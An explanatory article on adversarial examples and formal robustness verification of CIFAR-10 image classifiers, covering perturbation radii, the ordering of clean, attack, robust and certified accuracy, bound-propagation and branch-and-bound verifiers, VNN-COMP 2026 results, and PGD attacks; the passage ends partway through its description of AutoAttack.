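# Formal verification and measured robustness of image classifiers: what a "verified" label means on CIFAR-10

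## What does it mean for an image classifier to be robust?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It is robust on a picture if it labels that picture correctly and no sufficiently small change to the picture can make the label wrong. Researchers study robustness with attacks, which search for a small change that makes the label wrong, and with formal verifiers, which try to prove that no such change exists. Either way, they must first decide what counts as a small change, and then how to report the results alongside ordinary accuracy.

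Image classifiers are often tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created. The UCI Machine Learning Repository dates it to 2009 and notes that it has been widely used as a benchmark since then. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). Classifiers are trained on 50,000 of the images and tested on the other 10,000, exactly 1,000 per class, so one test image changes a classifier's score by 0.01 of a percentage point. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

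### From 3,072 numbers to ten scores

A computer stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, which give the brightness of red, green and blue. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255 so that each lies between 0 and 1.

The classifier turns these 3,072 numbers into ten scores, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. In the simplest design, which Farhadi and Pratt (2025) present in their University of Washington lectures as f(x, W) = Wx + b, each class has its own 3,072 weights, and its score is the weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Deep networks put many layers of computation between the pixels and the scores, and three building blocks come up again and again:

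- A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes max(0, x), which leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero.
- A convolution, as *CNN Explainer* (2020) describes it, slides one small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so each result depends only on a small neighbourhood.
- A residual connection, or skip connection, adds the input of a block of layers to that block's output, y = F(x) + x in the notation of *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015).

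A classifier's margin on an image is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Whatever the classifier's layers look like, its label is correct when the margin is positive. For example, if a photograph of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.3 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 0.8. If a change to the photograph pushes the margin below zero, the classifier gives a wrong label.

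### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no relevant difference, but which the classifier gets wrong. Such attacks are older than deep learning, and *Wild Patterns* (2017) traces them to work on linear spam filters in 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described and named the phenomenon in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Starting from correctly classified images, they used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label assorted photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a 0 to 1 scale, which is less than two steps out of 255. They report success with every network and every sample they tried.

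Random changes to an image do far less damage than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a set of grey-scale handwritten digits. The digits became hard for a person to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. So a classifier can do well on noisy images and still have no robustness to adversarial changes.

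In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an arithmetic explanation of why small changes to an image can fool a classifier. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m, then moving every input by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, raises the score by ε × m × n. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the increase is about 96m, the same as moving 96 inputs of average weight across their full range from 0 to 1. If the signs of the moves are random instead, most of them cancel, and the typical change in the score is nearer 2m. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same method to work, and a one-step attack based on this idea fooled a wide range of models.

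Researchers still dispute whether this is the whole explanation. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They estimate that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class span about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural photographs of that class span roughly 10 to 20. On this account, nearly any picture is close to one that the network would confidently label "cat".

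### How large is ε?

The usual way to make "small change" exact is the perturbation ball: all images whose every pixel value differs from the given image by at most ε. In symbols, with x the original image and i running over its 3,072 values,

B_ε(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }.

Mathematicians call this set the ℓ∞ ball. The limit applies to each value separately, so all 3,072 may change at once, each up or down. The two radii commonly used on CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255. The table shows their effect on a stored value of 100, with a radius of 0.3 for comparison.

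| ε | Steps on the 0 to 255 scale | Where a value of 100 can go |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 (about 0.008) | 2 | 98 to 102 |
| 8/255 (about 0.031) | 8 | 92 to 108 |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 24 to 176 |

A radius of 0.3 is nearly ten times 8/255 and 38 times 2/255. A perturbation of that size can make two pixel values 150 steps apart equal, which can remove most of the contrast in an ordinary photograph.

The 0.3 radius comes from work on MNIST. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.03, for CIFAR-10. MNIST images can tolerate the larger radius because their pixels are close to pure black or white. Goodfellow and colleagues, who used 0.25 on MNIST, note that people still read the altered digits without difficulty. Colour photographs lack this tolerance. Yet *TriGuard* (Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana, 2025),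 which prints a "verified" tick beside accuracy, lists a larger attack radius for CIFAR-10 (0.3) than for MNIST (0.1).

How much this matters depends on how close together real images of different classes lie. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compared every CIFAR-10 test image with every training image of another class. The closest pair was 0.220 apart, meaning that their largest difference in any pixel value was about 56/255. Between training images of different classes, the smallest distance was 0.212. A ball of radius 8/255 around a test image therefore falls well short of any training image of another class, but a ball of radius 0.3 sometimes contains one. A proof that the classifier's answer stays the same throughout the ball would then also prove that it mislabels a real photograph.

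Yang and colleagues conclude from the same measurements that the distances between classes do not rule out perfect robustness at the usual, smaller radii. A classifier could label each picture by whichever class has the nearest member. If members of different classes are always at least 2r apart, moving a member by less than r leaves it closer than r to its own class and farther than r from all the others, so its label cannot change. With classes at least 0.212 apart, r is about 0.106, well above 8/255. But this classifier would have to know every member of every class in advance, whereas a trained network has to generalise from 50,000 examples.

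At large radii, the data limits how robust any classifier can be. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) finds that every classifier must make some errors on CIFAR-10 once the radius exceeds about 0.2. Above 0.5, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

### Four accuracies and their order

"Robust" has a second sense that can cause confusion. Yang and colleagues call a classifier robust at an image if it gives the same answer throughout the ball, and astute if that answer is also correct. A classifier that always answers "cat" is robust at every image by this definition, but it gets only 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set right. To measure quality, robust accuracy therefore has to count the images at which a classifier is astute.

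Four percentages describe a classifier at a given radius. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly everywhere in their perturbation ball. This is the most useful of the four, but it is usually unknown because the ball contains too many images to check one by one. Attack accuracy is the share that the classifier still gets right under a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and that a verifier has proved robust. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives the usual criterion for such a proof. For each of the nine wrong classes, the verifier computes a guaranteed lower limit on the correct class's lead over that class, and the image counts only if all nine limits are positive.

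*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports three of the four for two seven-layer convolutional networks, one trained for each radius. The fourth must lie between two of the others.

| | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 79.21% | 53.69% |
| Attack accuracy | 68.39% | 36.69% |
| Robust accuracy | between 65.08% and 68.39% | between 35.84% and 36.69% |
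| Certified accuracy | 65.08% | 35.84% |

The order of the rows is no accident:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

A sound verifier never marks a false property as verified, so it certifies only robust images, and verified accuracy is at most robust accuracy. An attack searches only inside the ball of allowed changes around the original image, so a robust image survives every attack, and robust accuracy is at most accuracy under attack. The ball includes the original image, so an attack that may return it unchanged succeeds on any image the classifier already gets wrong, and accuracy under attack is at most clean accuracy.

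An attack that must always alter the image could by chance change a wrong answer into a right one, and accuracy under attack could then exceed clean accuracy. Careful evaluators avoid this by counting an image as an error under attack if the classifier already gets it wrong before the attack.

An extreme bound can determine robust accuracy exactly. Salvatore and colleagues describe an undefended WideResNet with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and an attack accuracy of 0% at 8/255. Its robust accuracy is also exactly zero, since robust accuracy cannot exceed attack accuracy.

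Some studies report adversarial error, which is 100% minus attack accuracy. Attack accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images, so adversarial error cannot be lower than clean error. For example, the 2/255 network of Melis and colleagues has an adversarial error of 31.61% and a clean error of 20.79%. If a table lists an adversarial error below the clean error, either the two were measured on different images or the figure labelled adversarial error is something else. It may be the share of initially correct answers that the attack overturns. For the same network, that share is 10.82 out of 79.21, or 13.7%, which is below the clean error and is a legitimate measure, but needs a different name.

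### From testing to proof

A failed attack does not show that a classifier is robust, because a stronger attack may succeed. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot explain that testing gives a lower bound on how often a system fails, while a security guarantee needs an upper bound.

The first tools meant to establish the upper bound were very limited. Goodfellow and Papernot credit the earliest, from 2010, to Pulina and Tacchella, who demonstrated it on networks with one hidden layer and fewer than a dozen hidden units. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) extended verification to deep image classifiers. Its tool divides the region around one image into finitely many steps and searches it exhaustively. On a CIFAR-10 network, it found slightly altered images of automobiles that the network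 labelled as a bird, a frog, an airplane and a horse. The tool's guarantee depended on assumptions, including that only some of the hidden units matter for a given input. Goodfellow and Papernot objected that the search could miss an adversarial example that breaks this assumption.

*Reluplex* (2017) followed within months. It uses the fact that a ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, and could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods. Its main test case was a set of 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs.

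## How does a verifier prove that no small change alters the answer?

A verifier has to reason about all the images in a perturbation ball together, and the usual approach is to pose a minimisation problem. Let m(x′) be the classifier's margin on an image x′. The task is to find the lowest value that the margin takes anywhere in the ball around the original image x:

m\* = min m(x′), over all x′ in B_ε(x).

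If m\* is positive, the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the ball, so the classifier is robust on that image. If m\* is negative, the classifier mislabels at least one image in the ball.

A positive lower bound on m\* is enough for a proof, so the verifier does not need to compute m\* exactly. Most of the methods below compute such lower bounds.

The proof holds for one image at one radius, so researchers repeat the computation for every image in a test set. For each image, they usually bound the correct class's lead over each wrong class separately. Subtracting the two classes' scores before computing bounds can tighten the bound on that lead. If "cat" and "dog" both depend on the same hidden unit, bounding the two scores separately would pair a low value of that unit for "cat" with a high value for "dog", although the unit has only one value at a time. *On the Effectiveness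 of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) avoids some of this error by building the subtraction into the network's last layer.

A network with a single input is enough to show how each method works. Let x range over [−1, 1], which is the perturbation ball of radius 1 around 0. The correct class scores 2·ReLU(x) + 0.5. The only other class scores x, which a skip connection carries straight from the input to the output. The margin is therefore

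m = 2·ReLU(x) − x + 0.5.

When x is positive, ReLU(x) equals x and the margin is x + 0.5. When x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and the margin is −x + 0.5. In both cases m = |x| + 0.5, so the true minimum is 0.5, at x = 0, and the network is robust on the whole interval. Nobody can work out the minimum by hand like this for a network with thousands of ReLUs, and automated methods differ in how close they get to it.

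### Three verdicts

A verifier returns one of three verdicts on an image:

| Verdict | What the computation produced | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | a lower bound above 0 | the classifier is robust on this image |
| Falsified | an image in the ball that gets a wrong label | the classifier is not robust on this image |
| Unknown | neither of these | nothing |

The lower bound of −0.5 in the third row is not evidence against the classifier, because m\* could be −0.5, 0.5 or 50.

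Users can always trust a "yes" from a sound verifier, as *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) puts it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that returns "unknown" for every case is sound. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines a verifier as complete if it settles every case when given enough time. An incomplete verifier may still return "unknown" no matter how long it runs.

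The problem a complete verifier solves is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no efficient general method is known. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the running time of complete verifiers grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. In practice, users set a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it also returns "unknown". On one CIFAR-10 network from the 2026 verification competition, a leading complete verifier left 14% of the test images undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

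### Interval bound propagation

A relaxation is a simpler description of the network that covers all its possible outputs and perhaps some impossible ones. The relaxation that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP). It gives each unit a lower bound l and an upper bound u, starting with xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε for each pixel, and computes these bounds layer by layer.

An affine layer computes weighted sums plus constants, z′ = Wz + b. Convolutions are of this kind too. Gowal and colleagues work with the centre μ and the radius r of each interval:

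μ = (l + u) / 2 and r = (u − l) / 2,

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

l′ = μ′ − r′ and u′ = μ′ + r′.

Here |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. Multiplying an interval by a negative weight swaps its endpoints but cannot make its radius negative, so the scaled radii never cancel when they are added.

For a ReLU the rule is simpler. Its output never falls as its input rises, so the ends of the input interval give the ends of the output interval:

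l′ = max(0, l) and u′ = max(0, u).

The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. The last layer computes the margin as 2 × ReLU(x) − x + 0.5. The intervals for ReLU(x) and x have centres 0.5 and 0, so μ′ = 2 × 0.5 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. Their radii are 0.5 and 1, so r′ = 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. IBP therefore places the margin between −0.5 and 3.5, so the verdict is unknown.

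The true range is 0.5 to 1.5. A margin of −0.5 would require ReLU(x) to be 0 while x is 1, but ReLU(1) is 1. IBP keeps the ranges of x and ReLU(x) but not the connection between them, so it has to allow for this impossible combination. Such errors compound in a network with many layers, and Gowal and colleagues concede that IBP's bounds can be quite weak on networks not trained with IBP in mind.

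### Two lines around each ReLU

A tighter method tracks how each unit depends on its input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose a ReLU has input z, which lies between l and u, and output h. There are three cases.

- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged, so h = z.
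- If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero, so h = 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, meaning that its behaviour is not fixed within the ball. CROWN then uses the lines

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for some slope α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line, αz, passes through the origin and never rises above the ReLU, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

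The verifier then works backwards from the margin to the pixels. It starts with the margin as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer and replaces each unstable unit with one of its lines. A unit with a positive weight gets its lower line. A unit with a negative weight gets its upper line, because multiplying by a negative number turns an upper bound into a lower one. The result is a weighted sum of the inputs to those units, which are themselves weighted sums of the layer before. Repeating the step through every layer leaves a weighted sum of pixel values that lies at or below the margin throughout the ball:

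m(x′) ≥ a₁x′₁ + a₂x′₂ + … + aₙx′ₙ + c.

The lowest value of such a sum is easy to find. Each pixel value moves by ε in the direction that lowers the sum, which gives

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain adversarial examples, applying it to a weighted sum that approximates the network. CROWN applies it to a weighted sum that provably lies below the margin.

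To draw the lines, the verifier needs l and u for every ReLU. It gets them by running the same procedure on each hidden unit as if that unit were the output. The amount of computation grows with the depth of the network but stays manageable. Zhang and colleagues report about one minute on a single processor core for a network with more than 10,000 units, whereas Reluplex could take several hours on a network with 300.

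In the example, the ReLU is unstable and has a positive weight, so the lower line applies:

m ≥ 2αx − x + 0.5 = (2α − 1)x + 0.5.

Over [−1, 1] the right-hand side is never lower than 0.5 − |2α − 1|. Everything now depends on the slope.

| Slope α | Line below the margin | Lowest value on [−1, 1] | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −x + 0.5 | −0.5 | unknown |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | verified |
| 1 | x + 0.5 | −0.5 | unknown |

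With a slope of 1/2, the term 2αx exactly cancels the −x from the skip connection. IBP cannot cancel them because it has already reduced both terms to ranges.

CROWN uses a fixed rule that sets the slope to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In the example, u and |l| are both 1, so every slope leaves the same area. The rule gives 1, and the proof fails. Fast-Lin, an older method, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u / (u − l). Here that is 1/2, and the proof succeeds.

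CROWN's rule did better than Fast-Lin's on larger networks. Zhang and colleagues tested a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 units per layer and computed the largest ε they could certify against one randomly chosen wrong class. The average was 0.00134 with Fast-Lin and 0.00169 with CROWN, a 26% improvement. Even 0.00169 is less than half a step on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, uses the same idea. As Rossetti (2026) explains in *Formal Verification for Safe Intelligence*, it gives each unit an interval, plus lower and upper linear bounds in terms of earlier units. It also accounts for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, so the certificate applies to the numbers a machine computes. Xu and colleagues place CROWN and DeepPoly in one family, and much of the later work builds on both.

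### Better slopes

A fixed rule can miss a good slope, as it does in the example. But every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound, so a verifier can search for the slope that gives the highest one. Xu and colleagues' method, α-CROWN, does this by gradient ascent, the same kind of repeated small adjustment that trains a neural network.

Suppose the search in the example starts from α = 1, where the bound is −0.5. Near this point the bound is 1.5 − 2α, so lowering α raises it. At α = 0.75 the bound is 0, and at α = 0.5 it is 0.5, which proves the case. A deep network has at least one slope for each unstable ReLU, and the search adjusts them all at once. It does not have to find the best values, because the bound is valid wherever the search stops.

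Before α-CROWN, complete verifiers usually relied on linear programming, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. For each unstable ReLU, a linear program can use two lower lines at once, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, which form a triangle with the upper line. In the example, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x together make 2h − x + 0.5 at least |x| + 0.5, so the linear program finds the true minimum of 0.5 without any choice of slope.

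Xu and colleagues cite a result by Salman and colleagues that the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program if l and u stay fixed for every ReLU. But slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later layers. By adjusting all the slopes together, α-CROWN can narrow the triangles and give a tighter bound than a linear program that keeps them fixed. It also runs well on graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many simple operations in parallel, while linear-programming solvers are hard to run that way.

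### Exact solving by mixed-integer programming

Even the triangle covers outputs that a ReLU cannot produce. With l = −1 and u = 1, it contains the point z = 0, h = 0.5, although ReLU(0) is 0. An exact description has to state that the unit is either on or off. Mixed-integer programming adds a variable δ for this purpose, which may only be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, the last condition becomes h ≤ z, so h = z, since h ≥ z as well. If δ = 0, the third condition becomes h ≤ 0, and the output is 0. If δ could take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions would describe the triangle again. A solver typically starts from that easier version and then tries 0 and 1 for the variables that matter. On the example, the solver returns 0.5.

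The difficulty is the number of on-off variables, one for each unstable ReLU. Gowal and colleagues used a formulation by Tjeng and colleagues with the commercial solver Gurobi and found that it could handle networks of moderate size. They allowed ten minutes per image and turned to a linear program if the time ran out. If that also failed, they counted the image as vulnerable to attack. Timeouts can therefore make their certified accuracy too low, but not too high.

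An exhaustive search can also find counterexamples that attacks miss. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten "eight" from MNIST for which a strong attack found no counterexample within ε = 0.1, after 200 steps from each of 10 starting points. Exhaustive search found an image within that distance that the network labelled "two".

### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers now use branch and bound, which combines quick lower bounds with case-splitting. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the basic procedure:

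1. Compute a lower bound for the whole ball. If it is positive, the image is verified.
2. If not, choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem in two. In one case the ReLU's input is at least 0, and in the other it is below 0. Within each case the ReLU is a straight line and needs no relaxation.
3. Compute a lower bound for each case. A case with a positive bound is finished, and any other case splits again on another ReLU.
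4. If every case ends with a positive bound, the image is verified. If a case yields an actual counterexample, the image is falsified.

In the example, a verifier that uses slope 0 or 1 gets a lower bound of −0.5 for the whole interval, so it has to split at x = 0. For x ≥ 0 the margin is x + 0.5, which has a minimum of 0.5. For x < 0 the margin is −x + 0.5, which stays above 0.5. The bound for the whole interval is the lower of the two results, so splitting gives the true minimum, 0.5, even without a well-chosen slope.

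Any sound bounding method can supply the lower bounds, but a weak one needs more splits. Suppose the verifier uses IBP and splits the range of x. The half from −1 to 0 immediately gets a lower bound of 0.5. For the half from 0 to 1, IBP still combines ReLU(x) = 0 with x = 1 and returns −0.5. The verifier needs two more splits, at 1/2 and 1/4, before every piece has a positive bound. This is manageable with one input, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and halving the range of each just once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces, which is why Xu and colleagues split on ReLUs instead.

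Splitting on ReLUs can also produce too many cases to check, since k unstable ReLUs give up to 2ᵏ cases, more than a million for k = 20. Verifiers therefore choose which ReLU to split first by estimating how much each candidate would raise the bound. They can also save time by splitting on several ReLUs before computing another bound. Ren and colleagues found that on each of their five networks, the bound held steady or rose in at least 96.6% of the steps from a problem to one of its subproblems. Because splits so rarely made the bound worse, they skipped intermediate bounds and reduced average verification time by 17 to 30%.

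### Using the split constraints

A split helps only if the bounding method uses it. In the earlier case x ≥ 0, the margin is x + 0.5, but CROWN minimises this over the whole ball, including the negative values of x that the case rules out, and returns −0.5. Narrowing the interval to [0, 1] solves the problem here. In a deep network, however, the condition applies to a hidden unit whose input depends on thousands of pixel values in a complicated way, and no simple change to the pixel ranges can express it.

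Wang and colleagues solved this with β-CROWN, which adds a penalty term for each split constraint. For x ≥ 0 the term is −βx, with β at least 0. Wherever the constraint holds, the term is zero or negative, so adding it can only lower the expression, and the result is still a valid lower bound for the case:

m ≥ x + 0.5 − βx = (1 − β)x + 0.5.

The lowest value over [−1, 1] is 0.5 − |1 − β|, which equals 0.5 when β = 1. For x < 0 the penalty term is +βx, and β = 1 again gives 0.5. The verifier tunes the βs and the slopes together by gradient ascent, and any permitted values of either give a valid bound.

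The penalty terms also eliminate many cases that contain no inputs. Suppose the network had another ReLU with input x − 0.5. Branch and bound could then produce a case with x < 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0, which is impossible. A method that ignores the constraints may return a negative bound for this empty case even after it has split every ReLU. Xu and colleagues had pointed out that branch and bound is not complete if this can happen, and their verifier used a linear program to rule out such cases. With β-CROWN, if both penalty terms have the same β, they are βx and −β(x − 0.5), which add up to 0.5β. Raising β therefore pushes the bound above zero, so the verifier can discard the case.

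Xu and colleagues report that branch and bound with α-CROWN was about 30 times as fast as a basic version with linear programming. Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN sped up verification by up to three orders of magnitude on a common set of CIFAR-10 problems. Their verifier can also stop early, because the lowest bound among the remaining cases is a valid bound for the whole ball.

### A falsified case

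Replace the constant 0.5 in the example with −0.1. The margin becomes

m = 2·ReLU(x) − x − 0.1 = |x| − 0.1,

and its minimum is −0.1. No sound method can now return a positive lower bound. A negative bound alone still leaves the verdict at unknown, since a poor relaxation might have caused it. To falsify the property, the verifier has to produce an actual input with a wrong label, and x = 0 is one: ReLU(0) is 0, so the margin there is −0.1. Anyone can confirm this by running the network once. Here the counterexample is the unaltered input at the centre of the ball, so the classifier was wrong before any change. This still counts, because the ball includes the original.

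A careless search could miss the inputs that change the answer, because the margin is 0.9 at both ends of the interval and negative only between −0.1 and 0.1, a tenth of the interval. An attack that follows the slope of the margin downhill reaches those inputs quickly from either side. Many verifiers therefore run an attack first and begin the slower search for a proof only if the attack fails.

### The verifiers of 2026

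Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, which ended in July 2026 with thirteen tools. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost, and let each team choose a machine with or without a GPU.

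A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, and an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. A wrong answer loses 150 points, which discourages guessing. When two tools give conflicting answers, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. They then rescale the points on each benchmark, a set of related instances, so that the best tool gets 100.

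The main track had 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The benchmarks include image classifiers, controllers and models of power grids. They still include the 45 collision-avoidance networks through which Reluplex became known in 2017. The table lists the four leading tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that came ninth.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
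|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 94% of the instances. It also won a smaller second track of six benchmarks, with the maximum score of 600. The tool combines the tunable slopes of α-CROWN with the penalty terms of β-CROWN inside branch and bound. It can also add cutting planes, which are inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of units, and it uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools, as in the previous year, compute linear bounds on GPUs within branch and bound.

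SuperSimple's results give a rough idea of what branch and bound contributes. The tool runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none settles the instance. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Attacks alone seem to find most of the counterexamples that any verifier finds, while most proofs seem to require more than a single round of bounds. The comparison is not entirely fair to SuperSimple, because it ran without a GPU and took part in only 17 of the benchmarks.

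Vibecheck, which came second, was written largely by an AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University describe it in the competition report as "vibe-coded". They built it over two months by directing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. They say it combines several established techniques, including mixed-integer programming and slopes tuned as in α-CROWN, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that they call "maybe new". Bak's earlier verifier, nnenum, came eleventh, though it ran without a GPU.

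Vibecheck finished within 3% of α,β-CROWN's score, and the organisers recorded no incorrect result against it. This is good evidence that the tool is capable but weaker evidence that it is sound. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they do not yet require tools to submit proofs in a checkable form. A tool therefore loses points for a false proof only if a competitor finds a counterexample for the same instance.

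## How do attacks and proofs together bound robust accuracy?

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so running a verifier and an attack on the same test images gives a range that contains the true robust accuracy. The width of the range depends on the network and on the quality of both tools.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the usual test of robustness in 2017. PGD needs access to the network's weights, because it works with a gradient: a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each pixel value, which give the rate at which some quantity rises as that value rises. The quantity is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. Melis and colleagues write it as

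L = log(1 + Σ exp(sᵢ − s_y)),

where s_y is the score of the correct class and the sum runs over the nine others. Take the photograph of a cat that scores 4.1 for "cat" and 3.3 for "dog", and ignore the other classes. The loss is log(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.37. It reaches 0.69 when the two scores are equal and goes on rising as "dog" pulls ahead.

The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point in its perturbation ball.
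2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step η, up where its slope is positive and down where it is negative.
4. If a value has left the ball, or the range from 0 to 1, put it back at the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Stop if the network's label is now wrong. Otherwise return to step 2, until the permitted number of steps runs out.

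In symbols, with Π for the projection,

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + η · sign ∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾) ).

Suppose ε is 8/255, η is 2/255 and a stored pixel value is 100. If brightening the pixel keeps raising the loss, PGD moves the value to 102, 104, 106 and then 108, where the projection holds it.

The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues based on weighted sums takes a single step of this kind. That step would be the best possible move if the network were a weighted sum throughout the ball. Because it is not, PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the slopes after each one. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label can instead lower the loss for that label, which changes the plus sign in the formula to a minus.

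PGD can easily miss a counterexample, even when the network has only one input. For example, a network with margin |x| − 0.1 is wrong only between −0.1 and 0.1. If the original input is 0.75, the margin is 0.65, so the network classifies it correctly. With ε = 1, the ball runs from −0.25 to 1.75 and includes the whole interval where the network is wrong. PGD always moves towards 0, where the margin is lowest, but it may not land in that interval.

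| Starting point | Step size | Steps allowed | Inputs visited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | any number | 0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25, … | no counterexample |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.65 down to 0.25 | no counterexample |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.65 down to 0.05 | counterexample, margin −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | counterexample, margin −0.1 |

With the first setting, the attack keeps jumping back and forth over the inputs the network misclassifies. With the second, it stops before reaching them. An evaluator who tried only those two settings would report that the network withstood PGD.

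The same thing happens in published evaluations. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a group of networks that vote together and that scored 30.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02, ahead of a leading rival's 27.8%. The original evaluation used ten steps of ε/10 each, just enough to travel from the centre of the ball to its edge, with none left for a change of direction. Using several random starting points per image can also raise an attack's success rate by 10% or more.

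### AutoAttack

To keep evaluators from choosing weak settings, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020, a set of attacks whose settings are fixed. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls. In the first row of the table above, halving the step at x = 0.25 would have taken the attack straight to 0.
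- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the border into a chosen wrong class.
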